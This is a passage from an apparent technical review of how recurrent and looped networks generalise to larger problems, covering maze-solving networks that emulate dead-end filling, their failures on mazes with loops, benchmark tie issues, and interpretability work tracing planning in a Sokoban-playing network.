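This account does not apply directly to transformers. A transformer's later layers can still access the individual symbols, so two strings with the same parity are not necessarily interchangeable. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on subtraction modulo 96, they found no clear mergers among its internal states. They found some mergers among its attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, but it is unclear how these could produce an algorithm. In tests by Pert and colleagues, transformers scored no better than chance on long parity strings.

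In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent networks and transformers on addition modulo m. Even at lengths covered in training, the recurrent networks used what they learned at one length to do better at others, while the transformers mostly learned a separate solution for each length. A recurrent network has to put everything it needs from earlier symbols into one state, and it applies the same step to that state whatever the length. An improvement to the step therefore helps at every length.

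Repeating a transformer block restores part of this advantage. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow five coloured balls through two to ten swaps, with recall and one iteration per swap. The networks got 90.6 percent of cases with 11 to 19 swaps completely right, but only 4.6 percent with 20 to 40 and almost none with 40 to 80. A larger block raised the result for 20 to 40 swaps to 35.1 percent but still failed on the longest sequences. Four swaps are enough to reach any arrangement of five balls, so the training data covered every arrangement and every swap from it. The networks failed because the step they had learned did not stay accurate when repeated many more times.

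Mazes are different because no finite automaton can solve mazes of every size. A machine that reads a maze row by row has to store which openings in the current row are connected through the rows above, since this determines which routes the remaining rows can complete. The number of possible patterns of connections grows with the maze's width, so any finite automaton has too few states for a wide enough maze.

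For tasks beyond finite automata, there may be no general formula for how large the training problems have to be. Chen and colleagues prove that none exists for context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings by comparing their strings up to the length the formula gave, and no program can decide this for all grammars. The proof is not about mazes, and it does not rule out a network learning a particular task.

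The maze networks, like the convolutional prefix-sum networks, avoid the limit on memory because their state grows with the problem. But the whole states for a 9×9 maze and a 59×59 maze cannot merge because they have different sizes. If merging helps these networks learn a rule for every size, it has to happen between the lists of numbers at individual cells, a case that van Rossem and Saxe's theory does not cover.

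## What maze networks do: filling dead ends

A network can handle mazes of any size if it applies the same rule at every cell and the rule depends only on nearby cells. Dead-end filling solves mazes this way, and it is the best-supported description of what the 2022 maze networks do.

### The algorithm

A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour. Dead-end filling works in rounds:

1. Find every dead end that is neither the start nor the goal.
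2. Close these cells by turning them into walls.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to close.

Closing a dead-end cell can turn its neighbour into a new dead end, so a side branch disappears from its tip inwards. Understanding-search's *iterated backfilling*, an example written for the maze software that Knutson and colleagues used, does this in one short loop.

In the small tree maze below, # is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal. Each number is the round in which the algorithm closes that cell, and dots are cells that stay open. A wall surrounds the maze.

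```
S . . 4 3 2 1
# # . # # # #
1 # . . . 4 3
2 # # # . # 2
3 4 5 6 . # 1
2 # 2 # . # #
1 # 1 # . . G
```

Five dead ends close in the first round. The cell marked 5 is a junction. The short branch below it is filled by the end of round 2, but the junction stays open until the longer branch to its left is also filled, at the end of round 4. The last side cell closes in round 6, leaving only the 13 cells of the route.

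### Why only the route remains

The algorithm never closes a cell on the route. Apart from the start and the goal, every cell on the route has two neighbours also on it, so none of these cells is a dead end while the whole route is open. This means no cell on the route can be the first to close, so none ever closes.

Every cell off the route eventually closes. Suppose the algorithm has stopped and one of these cells is still open. Closing dead ends never cuts a maze in two, so the cell is still connected to the route. Every open cell in its branch has at least two open neighbours, or the algorithm would have closed it, so a walk from the route into the branch can always leave a cell by a different side from the one it came in by. A tree maze has no loops, so the walk would never revisit a cell and would have to go on forever, which is impossible in a finite maze.

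The number of rounds equals the depth of the deepest side branch, counted in cells from the route to the farthest dead end, regardless of the route's length. A winding corridor of a thousand cells, with the start and goal at its ends, needs no rounds, while a short route with a deep side branch needs many. By contrast, a search that spreads out from the start would take 12 rounds to reach the goal in the maze above, and would then have to trace the route back.

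### Fitting the rule into the network

One round is easy to write as layers of a convolutional network. Let o be 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall or a closed cell, let s be 1 at the start and the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let N be the number of open neighbours. Then

u = max(0, N + 2s − 1) − max(0, N + 2s − 2),
o_new = max(0, o + u − 1).

The value of u is 1 if the cell has at least two open neighbours or is the start or goal, and 0 otherwise. An open cell therefore stays open only if u is 1. Each cell is 2×2 pixels in the images, so the pixel two places away in any direction is the matching pixel of the next cell. Two layers of 3×3 filters reach that far, and a third can finish the calculation, so the five layers of a DT-Recall block are enough.

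Each iteration extends the network's reach by two and a half maze cells, so over a long run it can complete at most two and a half rounds per iteration. This helps explain why large mazes take so many iterations. A 33×33 maze has 577 open cells, and the maze generator tends to make long, winding branches, so a single side branch can take up much of the maze.

### Two signals on a 33×33 maze

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained a network of the 2022 design on 9×9 mazes and ran it on one 33×33 maze. The researcher plotted each pixel's score for "route" minus its score for "not route" over 40 iterations. The researcher worked out a procedure from these plots and only afterwards found that it resembled a known algorithm called dead-end filling.

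In this account, two signals spread along the corridors, a negative one from the dead ends and a positive one from the start and the goal. Signals stop at a junction until they have arrived from all but one of its arms. The junction then turns positive if any of them is positive and negative otherwise, and a signal of the same sign continues into the remaining arm.

Pure elimination uses only the negative signal. Every open cell counts as part of the route until the algorithm closes it, so the answer is complete once the last side branch is closed. With two signals, the network also has to confirm the route, working inwards from both ends. In the maze drawn above, elimination finishes in round 6. If both signals move one cell per round, the positive signal from the start cannot pass the first junction until round 5, and the last cell of the route turns positive in round 9.

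Taken literally, the two-signal rule fails on some tree mazes. The positive signals from the start and the goal may both reach a junction while a deep side branch there is still unfilled. The rule then wrongly sends a positive signal into the side branch. A network that solves such mazes must handle this case in some other way.

The number of rounds a network needs to solve a maze could show which of the two procedures it uses. Suppose a maze has a route of 200 cells and no side branch deeper than four. Elimination takes four rounds, but two positive signals moving one cell per round need at least 100 rounds to cover the route. Ordinary test mazes distinguish the procedures less clearly, because large ones tend to have both long routes and deep branches.

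However, the time at which the network first gives the right answer may not be enough to distinguish elimination from positive signals spreading from the start and goal. If the output layers label undecided cells as route, the answer will be right before those signals meet. A better measurement would record when the score at each cell on the route stops changing. With two signals, cells near the start and goal should settle first and cells in the middle last, but there is no reason to expect that order from elimination. Nobody seems to have published either measurement, and the FAR AI account is based on reading plots of a single maze by eye.

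*NeuralSolver* (2024), which appears to describe the NeuralThink network under a later name, mapped which parts of the internal state had settled after each iteration on a maze image 61 pixels wide. These maps, again judged by eye, suggest a similar process, in which the network works on all the dead ends in parallel and moves inwards until it finds the route. Its training labels gave only the direction of the first step, not the full route, so they alone do not explain why it starts from the dead ends.

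### Agreement on wrong answers

Knutson and colleagues tested the idea by writing their own version of dead-end filling and comparing its output with DT-Net's on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, which they generated. Some of the mazes had loops, unlike the mazes used to train DT-Net and PI-Net. The two outputs were identical on 98.8 percent of the mazes and differed on about 1,700.

On a tree maze, every correct method produces the same image, so a match with dead-end filling shows only that the network got the answer right. DT-Net's output on these mazes matches a search that spreads out from the start just as well.

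Dead-end filling and shortest-path methods give different answers on mazes with loops. Each cell on a loop has two open neighbours on the same loop, so dead-end filling never closes it. The output keeps every loop in the maze, along with any corridor that connects the loop to the route, and is therefore wrong on every maze with a loop. Whenever DT-Net gives the same output on such a maze, it has made the same mistake.

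A shared mistake is also unlikely to be a coincidence. If 20 open cells lie off the shortest route, there are about a million ways to include some and leave out the others, and only one matches the output of dead-end filling. A network that simply failed on mazes with loops probably wouldn't produce that one repeatedly.

The 98.8 percent figure combines mazes with and without loops, so agreement could be weaker on the mazes with loops. But Knutson and colleagues also broke the results down by maze size and by how readily the generator added loops, and they describe DT-Net's agreement as nearly perfect. They also report that its output on mazes with loops did not change after 30 iterations. Dead-end filling would likewise stop changing the maze once it had closed all the side branches.

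PI-Net had a low agreement score. Its outputs usually looked much like those of dead-end filling, but some segments were missing on large mazes or mazes with many loops. The comparison required every pixel to match, so one missing segment counted as a complete disagreement. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net learned a less accurate approximation of the same algorithm. The evidence for this is weaker than for DT-Net, though, because dead-end filling leaves every route between the start and the goal intact and so never produces missing segments.

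Even DT-Net matches dead-end filling only on mazes that start at a dead end. With other starts, it gets some tree mazes wrong, although dead-end filling solves them all.

### Closed cells have to be able to reopen

Comparing outputs cannot show which steps the network uses, but the swap test by Bansal and colleagues rules out the simplest procedure, which only closes cells. DT-Recall networks recovered from a state that held the finished answer to another maze. In such a state, the cells off the old route are already closed, and the new route would usually pass through some of them, so these networks must be able to reopen cells as well as close them.

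DT-Net's mistakes on loops count against the literal form of the two-signal procedure. Under that procedure, where the route meets a loop, two arms of the junction belong to the loop and neither can fill first, so the positive signal never gets past the junction. The cells on the loop would never turn positive, yet DT-Net labels them as route. Its output layers may label undecided cells as route.

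There is also a rule that explains both results without any waiting. For each open side of each cell, the network could store a mark that says whether the part of the maze beyond that side is empty, meaning that it contains neither the start nor the goal. At every iteration it would update the marks in this way:

- A side is empty if the next cell is neither the start nor the goal and all of that cell's other sides are empty.
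- A cell is on the route if it is the start or the goal, or if at least two of its sides are not empty.

A cell has at most four open sides, so the marks would take up little of the 128 numbers the network holds at each pixel. In a tree maze, the marks become correct from any starting state, because those beside the dead ends, the start and the goal are right after one iteration, and correct marks then spread through the rest of the maze. The marks also work where the two-signal rule fails. A cell in a side branch has only one side that leads to the start or goal, so it is not labelled as part of the route even if information from both ends reaches it early.

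In a maze with a loop, this rule fails in the same way as dead-end filling. The marks that lead to the start or goal spread around the loop in both directions, so every cell on it ends up with two sides that are not empty.

If every side starts out marked as not empty, the rule closes side branches in the same order as dead-end filling, and the length of the route does not affect how long this takes. After a swap, some sides along the new route are wrongly marked as empty, and the corrections have to travel along the route from the start and the goal. Recovery should therefore take longer on mazes with longer routes. The published averages for the swap test do not separate short routes from long ones, so they cannot confirm this. Nobody seems to have looked for such marks inside a trained network, and other rules could fit the same results.

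### Comparing the steps as well as the answers

Knutson and colleagues say a network "emulates" an algorithm when it gives the same outputs, including the algorithm's wrong ones. They distinguish this from a stronger kind of agreement, in which the network's intermediate states also match the algorithm's intermediate steps. They cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) as some evidence that DT-Net matches dead-end filling in this stronger sense, but they do not describe what that paper measured.

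Testing the steps requires a reference order for closing the side cells. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses dead-end filling to compute one for a different type of network, which fills in the parts of its answer in a flexible order. For a maze network, the comparison would have to allow for speed, since one iteration may complete two rounds or only part of one. It should also include the order within each branch. Any local procedure is likely to settle some cells near dead ends early, but under dead-end filling specifically, a junction should stay open until its deepest side branch has closed.

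Copying the steps of an algorithm does not guarantee success on new mazes either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* (ICLR 2026) trained recurrent convolutional networks to follow systematic search strategies for mazes. The networks reproduced the strategies on test mazes, but in every test of generalisation they did worse than networks trained only on final answers. Performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections, whichever strategy the networks had learned.

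## Mazes with loops and other changes besides size

The larger mazes that Bansal and colleagues tested on were still tree mazes that started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed each of these features separately to find out whether the networks depend on them.

### Three rules with the same training labels

Three rules give the same answer on a tree maze: marking the only path, marking the shortest path, and marking whatever dead-end filling leaves. The rules differ on the maze below, which has a loop. As before, # is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal, and a wall surrounds the maze.

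```
S . . a a a . . G
# # b # # # b # #
x # b b b b b # x
x # # # x # # # x
x x x x x x x x x
```

Two routes lead from S to G. The upper route, through the cells marked a, has 9 cells, and the lower route, through the cells marked b, has 13. The maze therefore has no "only path", but it does have a shortest path, which is the top row. Dead-end filling closes the 14 cells marked x and then stops, because every cell still open, apart from S and G, has at least two open neighbours. The 16 cells left open make up both routes.

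If a wall replaced the first a, the maze would be a tree and all three rules would mark the lower route. Opening that wall creates a shorter route, so the b cells no longer belong to the shortest path, even though their neighbours have not changed. To label the b cells correctly, a network has to compare the lengths of the two routes in some way, which the training mazes never required.

### Adding loops

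To make mazes with loops, Knutson and colleagues generated a tree maze and then opened each remaining wall between neighbouring points with probability p. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls. The tree already connects all the points, so opening any of them creates a loop. Larger mazes have more of these walls, so they are more likely to contain a loop at the same p. The table gives the percentage of mazes without a loop, calculated from the number of walls.

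| p | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98 | 92 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 44 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 19 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The accuracy of both DT-Net and PI-Net dropped steeply as p rose from 0. Knutson and colleagues report that both networks failed on every maze with a loop because they always included loops in their answers. Accuracy at a given p therefore could not exceed the share of mazes without loops, so the steep drop shows how quickly loops become common rather than a gradual loss of skill. The scoring rule did not cause the drop, since it accepted any valid path of minimal length.

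Extra iterations did not help, because DT-Net's output on these mazes had stopped changing by iteration 30. The final output was different from the answer the test required. This would be expected if the network fills in dead ends, because that method never closes a loop.

### Starts with more than one open neighbour

For the other change, Knutson and colleagues kept the mazes free of loops but allowed the start to be any point except the goal and the points next to it. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 72 percent for DT-Net and 94 percent for PI-Net. More iterations did not help here either.

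These figures understate the problem, because some of the randomly chosen starts were dead ends, which both networks handle well. If one start in five was a dead end, for example, DT-Net solved only 65 percent of the mazes with other starts. Accuracy fell steadily as the start's number of open neighbours rose from one to four.

Dead-end filling would not fail this way, because it never closes the start and it fills a side branch leaving the start from the tip, as it does any other branch. DT-Net therefore differs from dead-end filling in at least one respect, as Knutson and colleagues also conclude. PI-Net, which matches dead-end filling less closely on other mazes, did better than DT-Net on these.

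Two observations by Knutson and colleagues suggest that the fault lies near the start cell. The networks failed on about the same share of mazes as the mazes grew, whereas errors that could occur anywhere would make failures more common in larger mazes. The mistakes were also often in the start cell or right beside it. But some outputs were missing large parts of the route, and the researchers found no consistent difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed.

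One possible explanation is that the network learned a shortcut that works on every training maze. If the start has only one open neighbour, that neighbour must be on the route, so a network could learn to mark any open cell beside the start without checking where it leads. If the start has more than one open neighbour, this shortcut would also mark the first cell of each side branch from the start. The two-signal procedure from the FAR AI account has the same flaw, because the start sends a positive signal into every corridor that leaves it.

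However, a network that always used this shortcut would fail on every maze where the start had a side branch, and both networks solved some of those mazes. The shortcut also would not explain errors in the start cell itself. The networks may use it some of the time, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

The original networks had never seen a loop, so Knutson and colleagues trained new ones on 9×9 mazes with p set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. For each setting they used 100,000 mazes, a tenth of them for validation. They trained three kinds of network:

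- DT-Net, with the same design and progressive loss as before.
- IT-Net, a new equilibrium network. It took the place of PI-Net, whose code was hard to adapt for training.
- FF-Net, an ordinary network with 30 separate layers.

They then tested every network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and p.

Increasing p from 0 to 0.01 in training sharply improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. At that setting, about 15 percent of the training mazes have a loop, and most of those have just one. Some improvement was to be expected because most of the test mazes also had loops, but the gain was surprisingly large given how few training mazes had them.

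The DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, as the original had. Networks trained at higher p had higher overall accuracy but extrapolated less well to larger mazes. Part of this drop in extrapolation may be because larger mazes have more loops at the same p, so only the loop-free test mazes isolate the effect of size.

The paper shows one trained network for each setting, and maze networks of this kind can vary widely between training runs. A difference between two neighbouring settings could therefore be due to chance. The overall trend is less likely to be, because it appeared in both DT-Net and IT-Net.

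Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, a thesis on the same experiments, took the sharp rise as a sign that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm. In the later paper, Knutson and colleagues call the rise only a possible sign of a switch and say that the new networks follow any such algorithm only approximately. They could not match the outputs to a known algorithm. The only pattern they found was that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes, which one would also expect from a network that had learned no general procedure.

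Loops may make extrapolation harder because the network also has to compare route lengths. In a tree maze, yes-or-no facts about each side of a cell are enough to find the route. No route in a 9×9 maze is longer than 49 cells, so a network that stores lengths as numbers would have to handle values in larger mazes that it never handled in training. It could avoid large numbers by using time instead, because a signal that spreads from the start at a steady speed reaches each cell by the shortest route first. Nobody seems to have looked for either method in the retrained networks.

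The training mazes alone do not determine what a network does with a loop. When all the networks were trained on mazes without loops, IT-Net solved more mazes with loops than the others did. In the two examples the paper shows, DT-Net kept the loops in both, while IT-Net gave a shortest path in one and a valid but longer path in the other. Which rule a network learns, among those that fit the training data equally well, must therefore depend partly on its design or on how it is trained.

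### A different goal or an unmet precondition

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be explained by goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its makers intended. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so training does not reveal the difference. In this case, the intended goal would be to find the shortest path, and the learned goal would be to keep whatever is left after filling the dead ends. Knutson and colleagues also ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

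This description fits DT-Net's behaviour on mazes with loops. The network can still remove side branches correctly, but its output is the exact solution to a different problem from the intended one.

One reply is that an algorithm can have preconditions. Binary search, for example, finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding the half that cannot contain it. It is still an algorithm even though it may miss a name in an unsorted list. Dead-end filling similarly requires a tree maze. If DT-Net has learned a correct algorithm for tree mazes, we should expect it to fail on mazes with loops.

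Knutson and colleagues came close to making this reply in an earlier version of the paper. They noted that the networks learned to find the unique path, so a loop may make the task "ill-posed". They added that a person might sensibly reinterpret the task as finding the shortest path, or any path.

The two readings describe DT-Net's behavior on mazes with loops in the same way, but differ on whether those mazes were part of the task. The training data cannot settle this. Even if someone intended the network to find the shortest path, no training label distinguished that goal from the alternatives.

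The reply is much weaker for open starts. If starting at a dead end counts as a precondition just because every training maze did so, then any other feature the training mazes share also counts, including their size. A network that had memorised the answer to every 9×9 maze would then count as a correct algorithm with the precondition that mazes are 9×9. To avoid this, a feature should count as a precondition only if the procedure actually relies on it, in a way that someone can state.

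Dead-end filling clears a side branch by relying on the branch to end somewhere, but a branch that contains a loop may not. On mazes with such branches, the algorithm produces a specific wrong output, and DT-Net produces the same one.

Nobody has done this for open starts. Dead-end filling does not need a dead-end start. The marking shortcut described above needs one, but it predicts more failures than DT-Net has. A network that solves some of these mazes and fails on others with no visible pattern seems to have an unreliable step rather than a precondition. Goal misgeneralisation does not explain these failures well either, because nobody has identified a goal that DT-Net's outputs would achieve.

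Training on tree mazes with open starts would help to settle this. If the new network solved all of those mazes but still kept loops, the fault would lie in a gap in the training examples, and dead-end filling would be an even better description of what such networks learn. Knutson and colleagues varied only the number of loops when they retrained. They answer "partially" to the question of whether the networks they tested learned an algorithm, and they base that answer on DT-Net alone.

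### Mazes with many shortest paths

Loops also complicate scoring, because a maze may have several equally short routes. Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30×30 mazes, gives only one as the right answer. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single maze in the benchmark can have between 10,000 and 10 billion shortest paths.

If a test accepts only the labelled path, a perfect maze solver that picks at random among 10,000 shortest paths will be marked right once in 10,000 mazes. To score well, a network has to predict which path the maze generator chose, a skill unrelated to finding short paths. The earlier work that supplied the generator avoided this problem. Huang and colleagues point out that it counted any shortest path as correct when its search broke ties at random.

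Ties between shortest paths also distort training. Networks like these learn to label each cell separately, so when a label is unpredictable, they can at best estimate how often that cell is on the chosen path. Consider an open square of 7×7 points with the start and goal in opposite corners. All 924 shortest paths cross the diagonal between the other two corners, but no point on that diagonal is on more than 43 percent of them. If the generator picks among the paths at random, a network that gives each cell its more likely label will leave the whole diagonal unmarked, and its route will have a gap in the middle.

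Knutson and colleagues avoided this problem in scoring, but it may have affected their training. At p = 0.99 almost every wall is open, and a fully open 9×9 maze has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners. If each label shows only one path, the networks trained at the highest values of p had to fit unpredictable labels.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are networks that repeatedly update two internal states, one more often than the other. Their makers trained both on Maze-Hard, with one labelled path per maze. When Huang and colleagues trained networks of this type on the same benchmark, training remained unstable even after extensive tuning. When they ran the trained networks for longer, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly.

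Huang and colleagues therefore made Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30 mazes that each have one shortest path. These paths average 120 steps, compared with 114 in Maze-Hard, so the new mazes are no easier by that measure. Networks trained on them did improve when they ran for longer. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to ties between shortest paths, which fits the argument above. However, the networks for the two benchmarks also differed in size and setup, so this was not a controlled comparison.

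The table gives results on Maze-Unique. The first three rows come from Huang and colleagues, whose own network is the Equilibrium Reasoner, and the last row comes from Salvatori and colleagues.

| Network | Weights | Mazes solved (%) | Largest maze tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 5.3 million | 0.3 | 30×30 |
| TRM | 2.6 million | 44.9 | 30×30 |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 2.6 million | 93.0 | 30×30 |
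| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | under 0.1 million | 99.9 | 120×120 |

Huang and colleagues shrank the networks for this task because larger ones scored too close to perfect to compare methods. The low scores therefore do not show what HRM and TRM could achieve at their normal size. The Equilibrium Reasoner's score also depends on longer runs and many restarts, which HRM and TRM did not have.

Only the last network could be tested on larger mazes. Salvatori and colleagues note that earlier networks of the HRM and TRM type accept inputs of only one size. Their network can run on a maze of any size because each cell exchanges messages with its neighbours using the same weights as every other cell. According to the paper's appendix, each cell also exchanges messages with three shared units, one for its row, one for its column and one for the whole maze, so information can cross the maze much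 faster than in a DT-Recall network.

After training on 30×30 mazes, this network solved 81 percent of 90×90 mazes and 47 percent of 120×120 mazes in long runs of fixed length. It did much worse when it used its learned rule for deciding when to stop, though that rule had worked well at the training size. The networks of Bansal and colleagues kept working at far larger multiples of their training size.

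The design alone does not explain the success at 30×30. Salvatori and colleagues also trained an older type of message-passing network with the same shape and number of weights, but computed the gradient over the whole run. It solved only 5.8 percent of the Maze-Unique test mazes. Most of the difference seems to come from training in short segments, each starting from the final state of the previous one.

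Instead of removing ties, researchers can accept any of the tied solutions. Salvatori and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which N queens must be placed on an N×N chessboard so that no two attack each other, with a few queens already in place. Many boards have several solutions. During training, they compared the network's answer with the closest valid solution, and in testing they accepted any valid solution. Their best setup, trained on 10×10 boards, solved 63 percent of 16×16 boards. The same approach would suit mazes with loops, although listing every solution is impractical when there are billions.

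Maze-Unique solves the scoring problem but makes the training labels ambiguous again. Huang and colleagues guaranteed a single shortest path by generating tree mazes, on which the three rules agree. They sampled the start and goal at random, so many starts should have more than one open neighbour. A score of 99.9 percent is therefore good evidence that a network can handle such starts, but it does not show whether the network would find the shortest path around a loop. Mazes with loops whose sides differ in length, like the one drawn above, would test this without creating ties.

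## A Sokoban-playing network whose inner steps have been traced

Most published evidence about the maze networks comes from comparing their answers with those of known algorithms. Researchers have traced the steps of a related network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, much more closely. Like the maze networks, it is a recurrent convolutional network that works on a grid and learned without seeing worked steps. The researchers found its planned moves in its internal state. When they changed some of these planned moves, the rest of the plan and the moves the network made changed too. This work grew out of the FAR AI analysis of a maze network.

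### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push one box at a time but cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. For example, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The training levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board whose outer squares are all walls.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network. Its recurrent block has three convolutional LSTM layers with 3×3 filters, and each layer outputs 32 numbers at every square. The network applies the block three times before each move and carries its state over to the next move. Every layer receives the current board at every iteration, so the design includes recall. Unlike the maze networks, the network also feeds back the average and maximum of each of the 32 numbers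 over the whole board, which lets some information cross the board in a single iteration. Ordinary layers at the end turn the state into a probability for each of the four moves.

The network learned by reinforcement learning. It played hundreds of thousands of levels for points, and training made moves more likely if they led to more points than expected. In the version that FAR AI later trained, solving a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again loses 1, and every move loses 0.1. The design includes no rules for how boxes move and no method for planning ahead. After a billion moves of training, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99 percent of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

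### Extra iterations before the first move

To test whether more computation helps, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten turns at the start of a level. On harder levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts, this raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found a similar net gain of 4.7 percentage points from six still turns, or 18 extra iterations. With the extra turns, the network solved another 6.9 percent of all levels but failed 2.2 percent that it had solved without them. Success fell slightly beyond 16 still turns, which suggests mild overthinking.

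The extra turns helped mainly by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with these turns, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too soon when it didn't have them. The network sometimes gains time on its own by walking the player in a circle before touching a box. Six still turns removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of still turns, the player then followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 moves in at least 60 percent of levels. Most circles therefore seem to serve as extra iterations, although each move lowers the score.

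Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many more still turns their network needs as distance grows. They built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that leads to another box. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no still turns when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Each still turn seems to extend the plan by about four squares. The prefix-sum networks also moved along their strings at a roughly steady speed.

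### A map of future moves

To find where the plan is, Bush and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) on the network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction a box would next leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Both could also predict "never". Probes given only the 32 numbers at that square did far better than probes given the board, and adding the numbers at the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped.

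Probes for each of the player's upcoming moves, in order, did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. A map suits a convolutional network because each square holds only its own arrows, whatever the size of the board.

The arrows were easier to find than expected from the probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels and labelled 59 of them path channels. A channel is one of a layer's 32 numbers, taken across all squares. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high value at a square means that the network will push a box right from there. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves further ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box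 right from a square and a later box down from the same square. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first has happened, and then moves to a short-term one.

To check the labels, the researchers erased the information a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, but let the network recompute the channels' values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels in this way lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

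### How a plan grows

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the filters that connect the path channels. They describe a procedure with these parts:

1. Filters that respond to the board mark the first step of a possible route beside each box and the last step beside each target.
2. Other filters extend these marks. If the network plans to push a box right from one square, the box will arrive on the next square to the right, so a forward filter copies the "right" mark there. A backward filter copies it one square to the left, where the box could have come from.
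3. Weaker filters copy marks between directions, which lets a route turn. Because they are weaker, routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
4. Walls and targets put negative values into the path channels, which stop a route from growing through them.
5. Where short-term channels hold different directions for the same square, each lowers the others, and the strongest remains.

In a corridor with a box B and a target T, the first two parts would work as follows if marks moved one square per round. The sign > means "push a box right from this square".

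```
Start     B . . . . . T
Round 1   > . . . . > T
Round 2   > > . . > > T
Round 3   > > > > > > T
```

The real values are graded and do not advance this evenly. The pattern in the filters for extending routes is also clearest in their average, because many individual filters shift it by a square or two.

Once a route joins a box to a target, similar filters plan a path for the player to the square behind the box. Four channels then pick out the planned direction at the player's own square, four more spread it over the whole board, and the final layers turn it into a move. After the move, the new board cancels the mark for the step just taken.

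The filters that extend a route also remove it if it fails. In one 20×20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction, and another route replaced it. The network can do this without the list of junctions to return to that a textbook search program would keep. The process resembles the negative signal from dead ends in the FAR AI account of mazes, except that it removes a route the network has already begun to plan.

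When the researchers made the values at that wall positive, the network's plan ran through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at points where a planned mark had lost more than half its strength beside a negative value. The change prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative values in short-term channels, which probably explains part of why the short-term figure is lower.

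They tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared in the state at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed in the state.

Another test shows how the network favours short routes. The researchers set the state by hand so that two routes, 13 and 7 squares long, were each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger signal. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network kept the shorter one. Routes grow at similar speeds, so the shorter one usually connects first. The network seems to favour short routes for this reason, not because it compares lengths. The maze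 networks retrained on loops might use timing in the same way.

### Changing the plan

The strongest evidence that the network uses these arrows comes from experiments that change them. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then used their probes to work out which numbers to add to the network's state to mark the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one.

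When one layer was changed at a time, the player took the long way and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases. For boxes, the success rate rose from 56 percent in the first layer to 81 percent in the third. Adding random numbers of similar size also worked in about 30 percent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 percent for boxes, so the box result is much weaker evidence in the first layer than in the third. After successful changes, the probes usually showed a connected new route, not just the added arrow, so the network had built the rest of the plan itself. In corridor levels like those described above, one added arrow could also replace the extra turns.

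In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar changes on standard hard levels. Changing a box's arrow produced the requested push in only 49 percent of cases, partly because many of the requested pushes would have made the level unsolvable. They therefore also used a more lenient rule, which counted a success if the network followed any one of the three other directions. Their 2025 study used this rule too, and the table gives the results from both studies.

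| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box arrows, found with probes (2024) | 82.5 |
| Player arrows, found with probes (2024) | 20.7 |
| Box path channels (2025) | 86.3 |
| Player path channels (2025) | 53.2 |
| Box and player path channels (2025) | 88.1 |
| Next-move channels at the player's square (2025) | 98.9 |
| Next-move channels over the whole board (2025) | 99.7 |

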